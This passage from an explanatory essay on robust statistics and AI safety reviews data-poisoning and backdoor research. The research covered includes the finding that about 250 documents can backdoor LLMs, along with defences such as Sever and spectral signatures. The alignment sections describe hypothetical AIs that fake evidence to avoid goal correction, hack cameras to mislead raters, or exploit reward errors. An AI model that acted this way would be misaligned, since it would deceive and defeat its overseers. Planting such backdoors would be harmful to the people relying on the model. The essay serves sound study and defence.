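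The certificates assume that there is enough training data for training loss to approximate test loss, and that discarding a few clean points makes little difference. Computing a certificate requires the clean data, so it can help evaluate a defence in advance but can't guarantee the performance of a system trained on data of unknown quality. The bound also fails for models with non-convex losses, such as neural networks, because an attacker might steer training into a bad solution that the calculation doesn't account for.

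Steinhardt, Koh and Liang later showed that stronger attacks could defeat several common data-cleaning defences, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018).

### Sever

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) made it practical to run the filter on gradients, using an existing training method. Steinhardt was one of the six authors. After training a model normally, Sever discards the points whose gradients lie furthest out along the direction of greatest variance, then trains again. The version with proven guarantees chooses its cut-off at random and stops when the variance is low enough. In the experiments, Sever removed a fixed share of the points in each of a fixed number of rounds.

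In one experiment, the researchers predicted the activity of candidate drugs from 410 measurements, using 3,084 training examples. They designed outliers that together cancelled the relationship in the clean data, so that ordinary regression would learn to predict zero for every drug. They compared Sever with RANSAC, with rules that removed the points with the largest loss, largest gradient or most unusual measurements, and with using no defence. When the outliers numbered 10% of the clean data, the mean squared error was 1.42 with Sever and between 1.51 and 2.33 with the alternatives. Without corruption, it was 1.23.

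Most of the alternatives to Sever did worse than no defence. They gave the outliers scores well within the normal range, so they mostly removed clean points, which gave the outliers more influence. The same outliers were far from the other points along the direction Sever used.

The other main experiment used 4,137 emails from the energy company Enron, each represented by 5,116 features, to train a linear spam classifier. The attacks came from the work that had defeated the simpler defences. When the number of poisoned emails was 1% of the number of clean ones, or about 41, Sever's highest error across all the attacks was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the alternatives. The error on clean data was 3%.

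With 3% of the training data poisoned, one attack raised Sever's error to 13.5%. Diakonikolas and colleagues examined 48 attacks, and Sever kept the error below about 7% on 42 of them but did much worse on the other six. In those six, the classifier had learned to classify some poisoned emails correctly, so these emails had no gradient, and Sever could detect them only after removing other outliers and retraining. A third round of outlier removal reduced the error to at most 7.4% on all six. But the researchers added this round after seeing which attacks succeeded, which a real defender could not do.

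The researchers also gave every defence the correct value of ε and tuned the underlying models on clean data. The samples were far smaller than the theorems for these problems require. The linear regression theorem requires on the order of d⁵/ε² samples, which is about 10¹⁵ for the drug data, before constants. The theorem for the spam classifier requires about d/ε, or 500,000 emails, and even then allows an excess loss of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 when ε = 0.01. The theory therefore motivated Sever, but its numerical bounds did not predict Sever's empirical success on these data sets.

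Diakonikolas and colleagues describe Sever as applicable to neural networks, but their main experiments used only linear models. For neural networks, the guarantee rules out only improvements from small changes to the parameters, which is weak protection against an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor.

### Spectral signatures

The attacks described so far are meant to make a model less accurate overall. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave only when a trigger appears in the input, so a standard accuracy test won't reveal it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) used robust statistics to find the poisoned training examples. Jerry Li also co-invented the filter.

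They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. To plant a backdoor, they took images from one class, added a small mark such as a single coloured pixel, labelled them as another class and put 250 or 500 of them into the training set. The trained network was as accurate on ordinary test images as one trained on clean data, classifying 92–93% of them correctly, but it usually assigned marked images to the attacker's chosen class.

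The defence represents each image by the list of numbers that one of the network's later layers produces. It filters each class once, removing the fraction 1.5ε of images that lie furthest out along the direction in which these representations vary most, and then trains a new network from scratch. A short lemma gives a condition under which this works. The clean and poisoned groups separate almost completely if each has variance at most σ² in every direction and their means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, which is about 11σ for ε = 0.05.

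The table gives some of the harder cases. Attack success is the share of marked test images that the network assigned to the target class.

| Target class | Poisoned images | Success before removal | Poisoned images left | Success after removal | Same rate for a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
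| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

In the first row, the defence left 57 poisoned images in the training data, but they were too few to reinstall the backdoor. A defence of this kind therefore doesn't have to find every poisoned example.

The method failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to the raw pixels, because ordinary images vary too much for one pixel to stand out. They think training amplifies the signal, since the mark is an excellent clue to the label and the network therefore learns to represent it strongly. They also tried earlier methods that, like Sever, apply robust estimation to training itself, but these did not reliably detect the poisoned images. A likely reason is that once a network has learned the backdoor, it fits the poisoned images well, so their gradients are small. Sever missed some of the spam for the same reason.

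Nothing guarantees that a network's representations of clean and poisoned images will be far apart. The lemma applies when they are, and in the experiments they were, for the attacks tried. A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the defence against a different attack, using sets of 800 images, of which 100 were poisoned, and specifying which class to search. The defence flagged 135 images in each set. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 was poisoned, and in the best case it found about half of the poisoned images. The representations of clean and poisoned images hardly differed.

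SPECTRE, which Jonathan Hayase and three co-authors published in 2021, uses more of the theory. Suppose honest representations have variance 100 in one direction and 1 in a second, and 5% of the images are poisoned and lie 8 units away in the second direction. The poison raises the variance there from 1 to about 4, but the variance is still greatest in the first direction, where poisoned and honest images don't differ. If the defender rescales the data so that honest points have variance 1 in every direction, the poisoned direction has the greatest variance.

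SPECTRE rescales the data using a robust estimate of the clean points' covariance. The ordinary covariance is computed from all the points, including the poisoned ones, so rescaling by it would give every direction a variance of 1 and erase the signal.

SPECTRE had mixed results in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which studied attacks on a technique that compresses a large training set into a few artificial examples. It separated clean from poisoned examples on a data set of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10, and its detection accuracy never exceeded 50% on a third data set. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the original spectral signature method to models trained on computer code. Every attack configuration in that study succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the training set poisoned.

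### Poisoning language models with 250 documents

Large language models are trained on text that comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this text, for example 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to poison in practice, because they are trained on more text and the attacker would have to plant more of it.

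Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and academic researchers. The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all in the two smaller sizes, received either half or double that amount. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

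The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers judged success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the generated text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the rises at the end of training exceeded 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor was about as strong and appeared at a similar stage of training. If the attack had required 0.1% of the largest model's training data, the attacker would have needed to plant about 155,000 documents of this length.

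Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They continued training a model with 6.9 billion parameters to make it switch from English to German after a trigger, using poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever the rate. They also fine-tuned a finished chat model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

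The study did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The backdoors were simple, and more complex behaviour might require more examples. But the central result held for more than one model and more than one behaviour, and it means that the percentage of poisoned data is a poor measure of the risk.

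### Why a tiny corrupted fraction can be enough

This finding is consistent with the theorems of robust statistics. In mean estimation, each clean point reduces the influence of the bad points because it is evidence about the mean. If 250 bad points lie at a fixed distance from the centre, multiplying the number of clean points by 20 reduces the shift in the mean by a factor of about 20.

Clean documents that never include a trigger phrase contain almost no evidence about what a model should do after it. Suppose a linear model has an extra input t, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. In all the clean examples t = 0, so its coefficient has no effect on how well the model fits them. The poisoned examples alone determine that coefficient, and adding clean examples doesn't change this. The corruption fraction is 100% among documents that contain the trigger, whatever it is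 in the data as a whole. Language models are more complicated because the same parameters affect triggered and ordinary text, which may be why clean training can erode a backdoor, but the linear case still shows why adding clean data need not help.

The theorems bound the average error over honest inputs. If the trigger occurs in one honest document in a billion and the model's loss there is 10, this adds only 10⁻⁸ to the average loss, so a backdoored model is as acceptable as a clean one by that measure. Sever's guarantee bounds the average gradient to order σ√ε. When ε is 0.00016%, √ε is about 0.001, so the guarantee looks excellent, but a model with a working backdoor could still satisfy it.

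As the training set grows, poisoning gets harder to detect but no harder to carry out. By a lemma of Tran and colleagues, a separation of √(6/ε) standard deviations between the poisoned and clean groups is sufficient for detection, where ε is the poisoned share of the data. If ε is measured in tokens, this is about 410 standard deviations for the smallest model in the poisoning study and 1,900 for the largest, though a defence might succeed with less. Detection was easier in the image experiments because the 250 poisoned photographs all carried the same label. They were only 0.5% of the training set but about 5% of the class that the defence was searching. Web text has no labels that would concentrate the poison in this way.

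It also has many genuine groups of 250 unusual documents, such as pages in rare languages or about obscure hobbies. A filter sensitive enough to catch every group of that size would presumably discard many of these too, just as the filter discarded the four people from Turkey.

Other researchers have looked for defences that don't depend on finding the poison. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) aims to remove backdoors without detecting them, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has studied theoretically when defence against backdoors is possible. A third approach does offer a guarantee for neural networks, by splitting the training data into separate parts, training one network on each and letting the networks vote. Each poisoned example can corrupt only one network, so it reduces the winning answer's lead by at most two votes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning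 with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines this scheme.

The voting guarantee depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, which fits the finding about language models, and it holds for any trigger. But to withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes, so the defender would have to train more than 500 separate models, each on less than 0.2% of the data.

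## Grants, acknowledgements and careers: who worked on both subjects

Jacob Steinhardt is the clearest case of overlap between the two subjects. He helped develop list-decodable learning, resilience, certified defences against data poisoning and Sever, and worked on AI safety during the same years. As a doctoral student at Stanford, he worked with Percy Liang, who received several safety grants. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had studied a related problem about honest minorities in 2014. According to the record, Diakonikolas, Kane and several others had general academic funding and were motivated by statistics and computer science.

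### Steinhardt's route to corrupted data

In a 2021 podcast interview, Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, Steinhardt described how he chose his research topics. As an undergraduate he planned to become a mathematician, but he wanted his work to have more effect on society. By 2011 he expected AI to have a huge impact within 50 or 100 years. He had read arguments that it could be very dangerous and others that it would be one of the best technologies ever invented, and he wasn't sure which to believe. Either way the question seemed important, so he went to graduate school in machine learning.

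His first doctoral research was on reasoning with limited computing power. Meanwhile, his interest in the risks of AI led him to ask how to specify what an AI system should do. He first thought about formal specifications, which state mathematically what each part of a program must do, but made little progress.

In 2015, Jacob Steinhardt spoke with Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety research, about computer security research that might become important once AI was much more capable. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015) lists him as both a graduate student and the organisation's science adviser. Steinhardt thought that computer scientists could verify only simple requirements, such as that a number stays within a range, and lacked the mathematical tools to state complicated requirements about the real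 world.

He then described ways that machine learning falls short of a reliable specification. One is that its usual guarantees apply only if new data resemble the training data, which nobody can check from a single input. Another is that a system can keep testing its beliefs about the world against new observations but may get much less feedback about what people want, especially if it is smarter than they are or acts too fast for them to respond.

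The second concern led Steinhardt to work on corrupted data. To learn what people want, a system needs a lot of data from people, and some of it will be wrong. He first looked for something like an error-correcting code for crowdsourced feedback. This became the problem of handling data with worst-case errors, and he and his colleagues realised that the mathematics applied to any corrupted training data. By his account, this work took up the last two years of his doctorate.

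Steinhardt gave this account about five years after the work began, and people often make their careers sound more orderly in retrospect. But the 2015 notes show his early interest in specifying what AI systems should do, and his first paper in this line of work was about human raters. He was also modest about his contribution, telling Imbue that people at several universities were thinking about these questions around the same time and that the practical significance of his results on corrupted majorities wasn't clear.

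This motive does not appear in the papers. Charikar and colleagues give reasons for studying mostly corrupted data that do not depend on a view about advanced AI. They wanted to know whether learning is possible at all in that setting, how to trade the quality of data against its quantity, and what robustness implies for mixture models. They also mention the need for systems that stay secure when an attacker controls some of the training data.

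On his Stanford web page, Steinhardt listed provably secure machine learning (systems that withstand every attack within a stated class) as a research direction and the long-term impacts of AI as a further interest. In June 2015, he wrote an essay called *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. His later doctoral thesis was called *Robust Learning: Information Theory and Algorithms*.

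In 2016 Steinhardt published work on corrupted data and also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, John Schulman and Dan Mané. In an announcement about its own funding, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016) identified Steinhardt, Christiano, Amodei and Olah as technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, which funded AI safety work.

After his doctorate, Jacob Steinhardt spent four months at Open Philanthropy and six at OpenAI, then joined the statistics faculty at UC Berkeley in 2019. He told Imbue that his time at OpenAI had made him much more interested in large experiments, because effects seen at large scale often don't appear at small scale. By 2021 he was working on ways to measure what AI systems can do, including a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A later Hertz Foundation profile, *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*, gives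 his main aim as making machine learning systems reliable and aligned with human values, and lists robustness as one of several topics.

### Christiano's reputation systems and the crowdsourcing paper

Steinhardt and Christiano also taught together at the Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC). Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*, reports that they founded it with three others in 2012. Each summer, the two-week programme took 30 to 35 mathematically gifted high school students. In 2016 and 2017 it held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risks. Steinhardt taught machine learning, and Christiano taught classes called "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding". The instructors say they did not push students towards careers in AI.

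Christiano had already touched on a problem like Steinhardt's. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) considered a large online community in which a fraction α of the users are honest and all the rest may conspire to exploit them. Users meet in pairs and decide whether to interact. In his main example, one user can do another a favour that costs 1 and is worth slightly more than 1 on average, but is sometimes worth nothing. If the recipient reports no benefit, other users can't tell whether the favour failed by chance or one of the two is lying.

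The aim is for honest users to do almost as well as if they had known one another from the start and dealt only with one another. Christiano's algorithm keeps a table of the probability that each pair of users should interact, initially 1 for every pair. After each meeting, it uses the results so far to decide which links to weaken and which to restore. In his proof, Christiano considers one adjustment that strengthens every link between honest users and cuts every link from them to outsiders. If the honest users were doing much worse than they could, this adjustment would noticeably improve the table. But the learning method guarantees that no fixed adjustment of this kind would have done much better than the ones it made, so the honest users must already be doing nearly as well as possible.

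After k rounds per user, the average honest user falls short of the ideal by at most order ρk^(2/3)/α, where ρ bounds the gain or loss from one interaction. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the community or on what dishonest users do. But honest users may have to wait a long time to benefit. Suppose half the users are honest, and each favour loses the giver 1 and gains the receiver 3 half the time and nothing otherwise. The ideal gain is then 0.25k and the possible shortfall is 6k^(2/3), so the guarantee becomes positive only after about 14,000 rounds per user, ignoring constants. If a tenth of the users are honest, it takes about 216 million rounds.

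The guarantee holds for every possible honest group at once, much as in list-decodable learning, so groups with incompatible tastes can coexist. Christiano introduced the problem as one of trust in online communities, with applications to choosing merchants, films and restaurants, and did not connect it to AI safety then.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied how a manager can find the best items in a large collection when some raters are unreliable. The manager asks many people to rate a few items each and personally rates a small number. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, and the others may collude. The motivating examples include students who grade one another's work in online courses, firms that plant favourable reviews of their own products, and large crowdsourced data sets.

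Each person rates so few items that two raters seldom have any in common, so Steinhardt and colleagues can't compare raters directly. Instead, they use a convex program to estimate a list of top items for every rater. They choose lists that fit the observed ratings, but limit how many different patterns the lists can contain. Reliable raters broadly agree, so a single pattern fits all of them. They also require every list to have the same length, because otherwise a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to only a tenth.

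The manager then compares the lists with a few personal ratings and combines the lists that agree best. When fewer than half the raters are reliable, these personal ratings are necessary because dishonest raters could otherwise copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly but swap the items around. The manager's ratings serve the same purpose as the trusted points in semi-verified learning.

If there are as many raters as items, the work required from each person doesn't grow with their number. Each rater must give on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings, where α is the share of raters who are reliable, β is the share of items to select, and ε is the allowed loss in average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. With half the raters reliable, half the items to select and ε = 0.1, that is 160,000 ratings per rater, ignoring constant factors. The manager must give about 740. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge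 that the number per rater is probably higher than necessary, while the manager's number is close to the minimum.

The crowdsourcing paper leads directly to the work on corrupted majorities. Charikar and colleagues describe the paper as an early version of *Learning from Untrusted Data*. It is less closely connected to Christiano's paper. Both papers show how to protect an honest minority from a coordinated majority, using matrix methods to pool information across people who have little direct contact. But Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar took their techniques from matrix completion (filling in the missing entries of a table) and from methods for finding communities in networks.

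The tasks also differ. Christiano's algorithm makes decisions over time and learns from the payoffs that users report. The 2016 algorithm selects items once, from a fixed set of ratings, to match the manager's judgement, so it is not an extension of Christiano's protocol. The two men knew each other and worked on similar problems, so an exchange of ideas is plausible, but the mathematics does not prove that one took place.

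### Safety grants at Stanford and Berkeley

In the acknowledgements of *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Steinhardt credits a Hertz Foundation fellowship, a US National Science Foundation graduate fellowship and "a Future of Life Institute grant". The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from new technologies. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded its AI safety grants.

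The acknowledgement doesn't identify the grant, but there are two candidates. One is an award of $88,050 in Steinhardt's own name, which paid for SPARC rather than for research on robust statistics. The other is an award of $255,160 to Liang for a project on failure detection and robustness, described in Kumar's *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (2016). Liang's grant is the better fit because it paid for machine learning research. The institute's publication lists don't show which grant was meant, since they credit the same paper by Steinhardt and Liang to both.

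Liang's proposal dealt mainly with differences between training and use, rather than corrupted training data, so its worst-case element differed from the filter's. He planned to train models that would perform well on every distribution within a "safe" family, so that a system trained in one setting would remain reliable in another. He also planned to study how a system can detect that its assumptions have failed and switch to a fallback.

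Both subjects came up at a workshop on reliable machine learning in June 2016, which Kumar lists among the project's activities. Participants discussed attacks on both training and test data, and Liang thought a research community was forming around these questions.

Liang received a much larger grant in May 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* describes an award of $1,337,600 over four years for AI safety and alignment research by Liang and about three graduate students. Robustness against adversarial attacks was one of four possible topics. Liang expected to spend about 20% of his research time on the project. He thought the general principles it produced were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, though that benefit would be much harder to evaluate than progress on the immediate problems.

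The certified-defence paper by Steinhardt and colleagues, including Liang, appeared in June 2017, after the grant was awarded but a month before the grant period began. The dates alone do not show whether the grant paid for any of the work, but the paper's subject was close to what the funder wanted to support.

The table lists the main awards to Steinhardt and Liang for which the amount is public.

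| Awarded | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2015 | Steinhardt | $88,050 | Summer programme for high school students | Kumar |
| About 2015 | Liang | $255,160 | Failure detection and robustness | Kumar |
| May 2017 | Liang | $1,337,600 over four years | AI safety and alignment, including adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
| After 2017 | Liang | $1,500,000 over three years | AI safety and alignment | Open Philanthropy |
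| December 2019 | Steinhardt's group | $1,111,000 over three years | Robustness, value learning, aggregating preferences and other topics | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | Steinhardt's laboratory | $2,587,634 over three years | Computing for AI safety research | Good Ventures |

Good Ventures is a philanthropic foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. Only the two grants from the Future of Life Institute, worth about $343,000 together, came early enough to explain the breakthroughs of 2016, and a quarter of that money went to the summer programme. The other four awards, which total about $6.5 million, came later and supported broad research groups. Robust statistics was at most a small part of their work.

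Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, also gave Stanford $100,000 for work on machine learning security by Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. It said that such work "probes worst-case performance of learned models" and could help ensure that models do the right thing in new situations. It made another grant of $330,792 for Dimitris Tsipras, also at Stanford, to study adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". Neither grant was for robust statistics in the sense of the 2016 papers, but both supported research on worst-case performance.

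### Researchers with no documented safety motive

Other contributors acknowledge different funding. In their 2019 survey, Diakonikolas and Kane each credit an NSF award for early-career faculty and a Sloan Foundation fellowship. They present the subject as a long-standing problem in statistics and cite outliers, data poisoning and the need for fast algorithms as their motives. Researchers can be interested in data poisoning without being interested in AI safety, since spam filters and recommendation systems already face such attacks.

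Steinhardt's co-authors on *Learning from Untrusted Data* had similar support. Charikar credits three NSF grants and a Simons Foundation award, and Valiant credits an NSF award, a Sloan fellowship and an Okawa Foundation grant. Neither lists a safety grant, although both worked on the same theorems as Steinhardt.

Acknowledgements are weak evidence about motives, however. Two of Steinhardt's three sources of support were general fellowships. Without the reference to the Future of Life Institute, his funding would have looked as ordinary as Valiant's, even though he was already advising a safety funder. Other researchers may also have been concerned about AI safety without saying so in a paper.

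A researcher can accept a safety grant without sharing all of the funder's views. Open Philanthropy was highly confident that Liang shared its interests and values, but disagreed with him about which problems and approaches were most important. It left his research agenda open instead of settling those disagreements first.

The order of events is better evidence about whether AI safety caused the revival of robust statistics. Nine people wrote the two breakthrough papers of 2016, and none is a named recipient of the safety grants described here. Charikar and colleagues treat both papers as existing work and compare their results with them. Steinhardt's publication list has no joint paper with any of the nine until Sever in 2018. The first fast algorithms therefore appeared with no documented contribution of money or people from AI safety.

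The evidence that safety concerns influenced the research is stronger for the work on corrupted majorities. Steinhardt traced that work to the problem of using unreliable feedback to learn what people want, and the crowdsourcing paper fits his account. But the idea of list-decodable learning dated from 2008, and Charikar and Valiant may have had entirely different reasons for taking part. Safety concerns probably influenced when Steinhardt took up the problem and how he approached it, but nothing in the record shows that the results would not have appeared without them.

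## Worst-case arguments about AI alignment by the same researchers

Steinhardt and Christiano both wrote about the guarantees that a safe AI system would need. In 2014 Steinhardt doubted that the most extreme scenarios were a useful test of a technique, whereas Christiano came to base his research on them. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that Christiano founded in 2021, later formalized part of the problem he studied as theorems about backdoors.

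### The 2014 exchange about guarantees

In 2014 Steinhardt published *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* on LessWrong, a forum where people often discussed the dangers of AI. Bayesian methods, which start with a probability for every hypothesis and revise it as evidence arrives, were popular there. Steinhardt defended frequentist methods, which offer performance guarantees under stated assumptions. He cited robust statistics as one example, and published his first results in that field two years later.

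His main example was online learning. Suppose a gambler bets on a series of horse races and hears from N advisers before each one. The gambler's regret is the total penalty for the bets, minus the total penalty from following the single best adviser throughout. A standard algorithm gives each adviser a weight and reduces it whenever the adviser does badly. If every penalty is between 0 and 1, the regret after T races is at most √(T log N / 2). With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, that is about 322, or 0.03 per race. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the results.

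Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, asked in the comments how such a guarantee would handle an AI that maximises smiles. While it is weak, the AI makes people smile by making them happy. Once it is clever enough, it realises that its programmers would want to correct its goal, so it fakes the evidence until it has the technology to cover the world in tiny smiling faces. Until then, its record could match that of an AI that wants people to be happy. Yudkowsky originally used this scenario to argue against guarantees based on an AI's past behaviour. His rough proposal was an AI that treats its goal as uncertain and asks its programmers when the evidence about what they want is ambiguous.

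Steinhardt called the scenario "a very bad testing ground", because nobody could say without a lot of hand-waving whether a technique would solve it. He also doubted the problem would arise, since he expected any agent functioning near human level to cope with a change of context. Another commenter objected that people very often make mistakes when the context changes.

Steinhardt sketched an answer anyway. The AI would use online learning with an extra action, "query programmer", which always carries a small penalty, such as 0.001. The penalty is small enough that the AI would ask whenever it was seriously uncertain, but large enough that it would eventually act alone. He acknowledged that somebody would still have to bound the regret of the other actions, and thought his sketch needed about as much further work as Yudkowsky's.

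Both sketches rely on the AI seeking the answer, but an AI that has already settled on the wrong goal has no reason to ask. The regret bound is also weak protection against a single disaster, because it is proportional to the largest possible penalty. If a catastrophe counts as a penalty of a million, the bound for 10,000 rounds rises from 322 to 322 million, which would allow 322 catastrophes.

Steinhardt also argued that nobody can guarantee anything without assumptions. For any computer program that might describe the world, there is another, not much longer, that behaves identically until the next decision and then gives that decision a very bad outcome. A Bayesian gives the second program a low probability, but Steinhardt thought this hid the problem without solving it. He considered it important to ask which assumptions would justify confidence about actions with sudden, extreme effects.

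Robust statistics assumes that the adversary can corrupt at most a fraction ε of the data. Neither Steinhardt nor Yudkowsky had a comparable limit on how an AI's future behaviour might differ from its past.

### Accidents in ordinary machine learning

Steinhardt gave more attention to advanced AI in his June 2015 essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He divided the challenges into "ordinary engineering" and "extraordinary engineering" and discussed how near-term research could serve long-term goals. The essay covered technology that could outperform people in all or nearly all domains, and systems only somewhat more capable than those that existed then.

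A year later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, credited informal writing by two of the six authors as an inspiration. One of the two was Christiano and the other was evidently Steinhardt. The paper concerns accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It illustrates five problems with an office-cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route.
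- It might close its eyes if its reward depends on seeing no mess.
- It might throw away a phone because it can't ask about every object.
- It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It might use methods from a factory floor that are dangerous in an office.

Amodei and colleagues thought that researchers could study accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which announced the paper, Olah described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". The disagreement was about which examples to study, since the paper still called for safety methods that would stay relevant as systems became more powerful.

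Some of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" involve an adversary. Amodei and colleagues describe a learning system as adversarial toward its reward function, because it will exploit any error in how the designer specified the reward. They warn that a learned reward function in a high-dimensional space may be vulnerable if its values are far too high along even one dimension. The filter algorithm in robust statistics deals with a similar weakness, but its adversary chooses bad data once, whereas a learning system can keep searching for a flaw.

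One remedy they suggest is a second agent that looks for situations the first agent rates highly but a person would not. The second agent would have to be more powerful than the first. Another is a "trip wire", a deliberate vulnerability that designers monitor to see whether the system exploits it. A sufficiently capable system might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while misbehaving elsewhere.

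The paper also discusses worst-case criteria for systems that learn by trial and error. Suppose one way of mopping earns 10 points in 999 runs out of 1,000 and loses 5,000 points in the other run. Its average is about 5 points, which is higher than the 4 points a cautious method always earns. A designer who ranks methods by their worst outcome would choose the cautious one. Other criteria in the same literature limit the probability of a very bad outcome or penalise variation in the results.

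For new environments, Amodei and colleagues set the more modest goal that a system should often perform well and should recognise when it is performing badly. They compare a guarantee to a contract in software engineering. Most machine-learning systems have a brittle contract, which requires them to work only if new data follow the same distribution as the training data. A better contract would assume less. In linear regression, for example, it can be enough to assume that the noise averages zero for every input, without specifying its distribution. Resilience plays a similar role in robust statistics.

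### Christiano's search for failure stories

In a February 2018 post, Christiano argued that good average performance is not enough for a powerful AI system, because one failure could cause irreversible damage. He restricted the problem to malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful, and set aside failures caused by incompetence. He also assumed an overseer much smarter than the system, perhaps a person working with many AI assistants, who could recognise a harmful action when they saw it. Even so, he considered worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with existing techniques might be impossible.

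Christiano considered three approaches. The first was adversarial training, in which an adversary looks for inputs that make the system fail and the developers train the system on those inputs. He pointed out that the search may never find every failure. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, a year of searching finds about two dozen, and doubling the search time adds only one more.

Verification aims for a mathematical certificate that covers every input. One of his examples was a method from *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, which Steinhardt wrote with Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang. The obstacle is that a certificate needs a formal statement of what counts as harmful.

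Transparency means examining how the system reaches its decisions. Christiano reasoned that a malign failure would have to use some parts of the network that are active during training, because training improves only those parts. Researchers might therefore find the danger by studying the network on ordinary training data, without guessing which input would trigger it.

A commenter replied that adversarial training would have to find every kind of failure, and that transparency reduces risk without guaranteeing anything. The commenter also thought verification would probably need far more computation than training. Christiano answered that it might not if the safety property were easy to satisfy and the task were hard.

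Christiano set out a general method in *My research methodology* (2021). He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ways of avoiding this depend on what neural networks happen to learn, which nobody knows in advance. He therefore looks for a training algorithm that would work whatever networks turn out to learn and is efficient enough for developers to use. He proposes an algorithm, tries to tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment, and abandons or repairs the algorithm if he succeeds.

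He illustrates this with three rounds. In the first, people rate predicted camera footage, and the AI looks for plans whose footage they will like. This could fail if the AI understands the world better than the raters do, gains influence in ways they can't see, and uses it to hack the cameras. In the second round, AI assistants help the raters. This fails if the AI's knowledge of events off camera came from a search too large to divide among the assistants.

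In the third round, the algorithm looks for a model of the world that people can understand. Christiano imagined an AI that simulates individual atoms and reads the camera data straight from the simulation. He then noticed that this is impossible, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. But the objection did not apply to a version in which the AI uses simpler concepts that are still alien to people, so he went back to improving the algorithm.

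The standard is deliberately strict. He did not know whether the AI in the first story would ever hack the cameras, but he rejected the algorithm because the story was consistent with everything he knew. He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. If the search failed, he hoped at least to identify simple cases in which misalignment looks inevitable. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the method may miss solutions that exploit the structure of realistic models, but values it because it can rule out ideas quickly on paper.

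Christiano accepted that his worst case is less precise than a theorist's. A theorist can specify every connection in a network on which an algorithm runs slowly, but nobody can specify every detail of a story about the world. He compared his approach to early cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into definitions. When Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked how compelling a failure story has to be, Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until proven otherwise.

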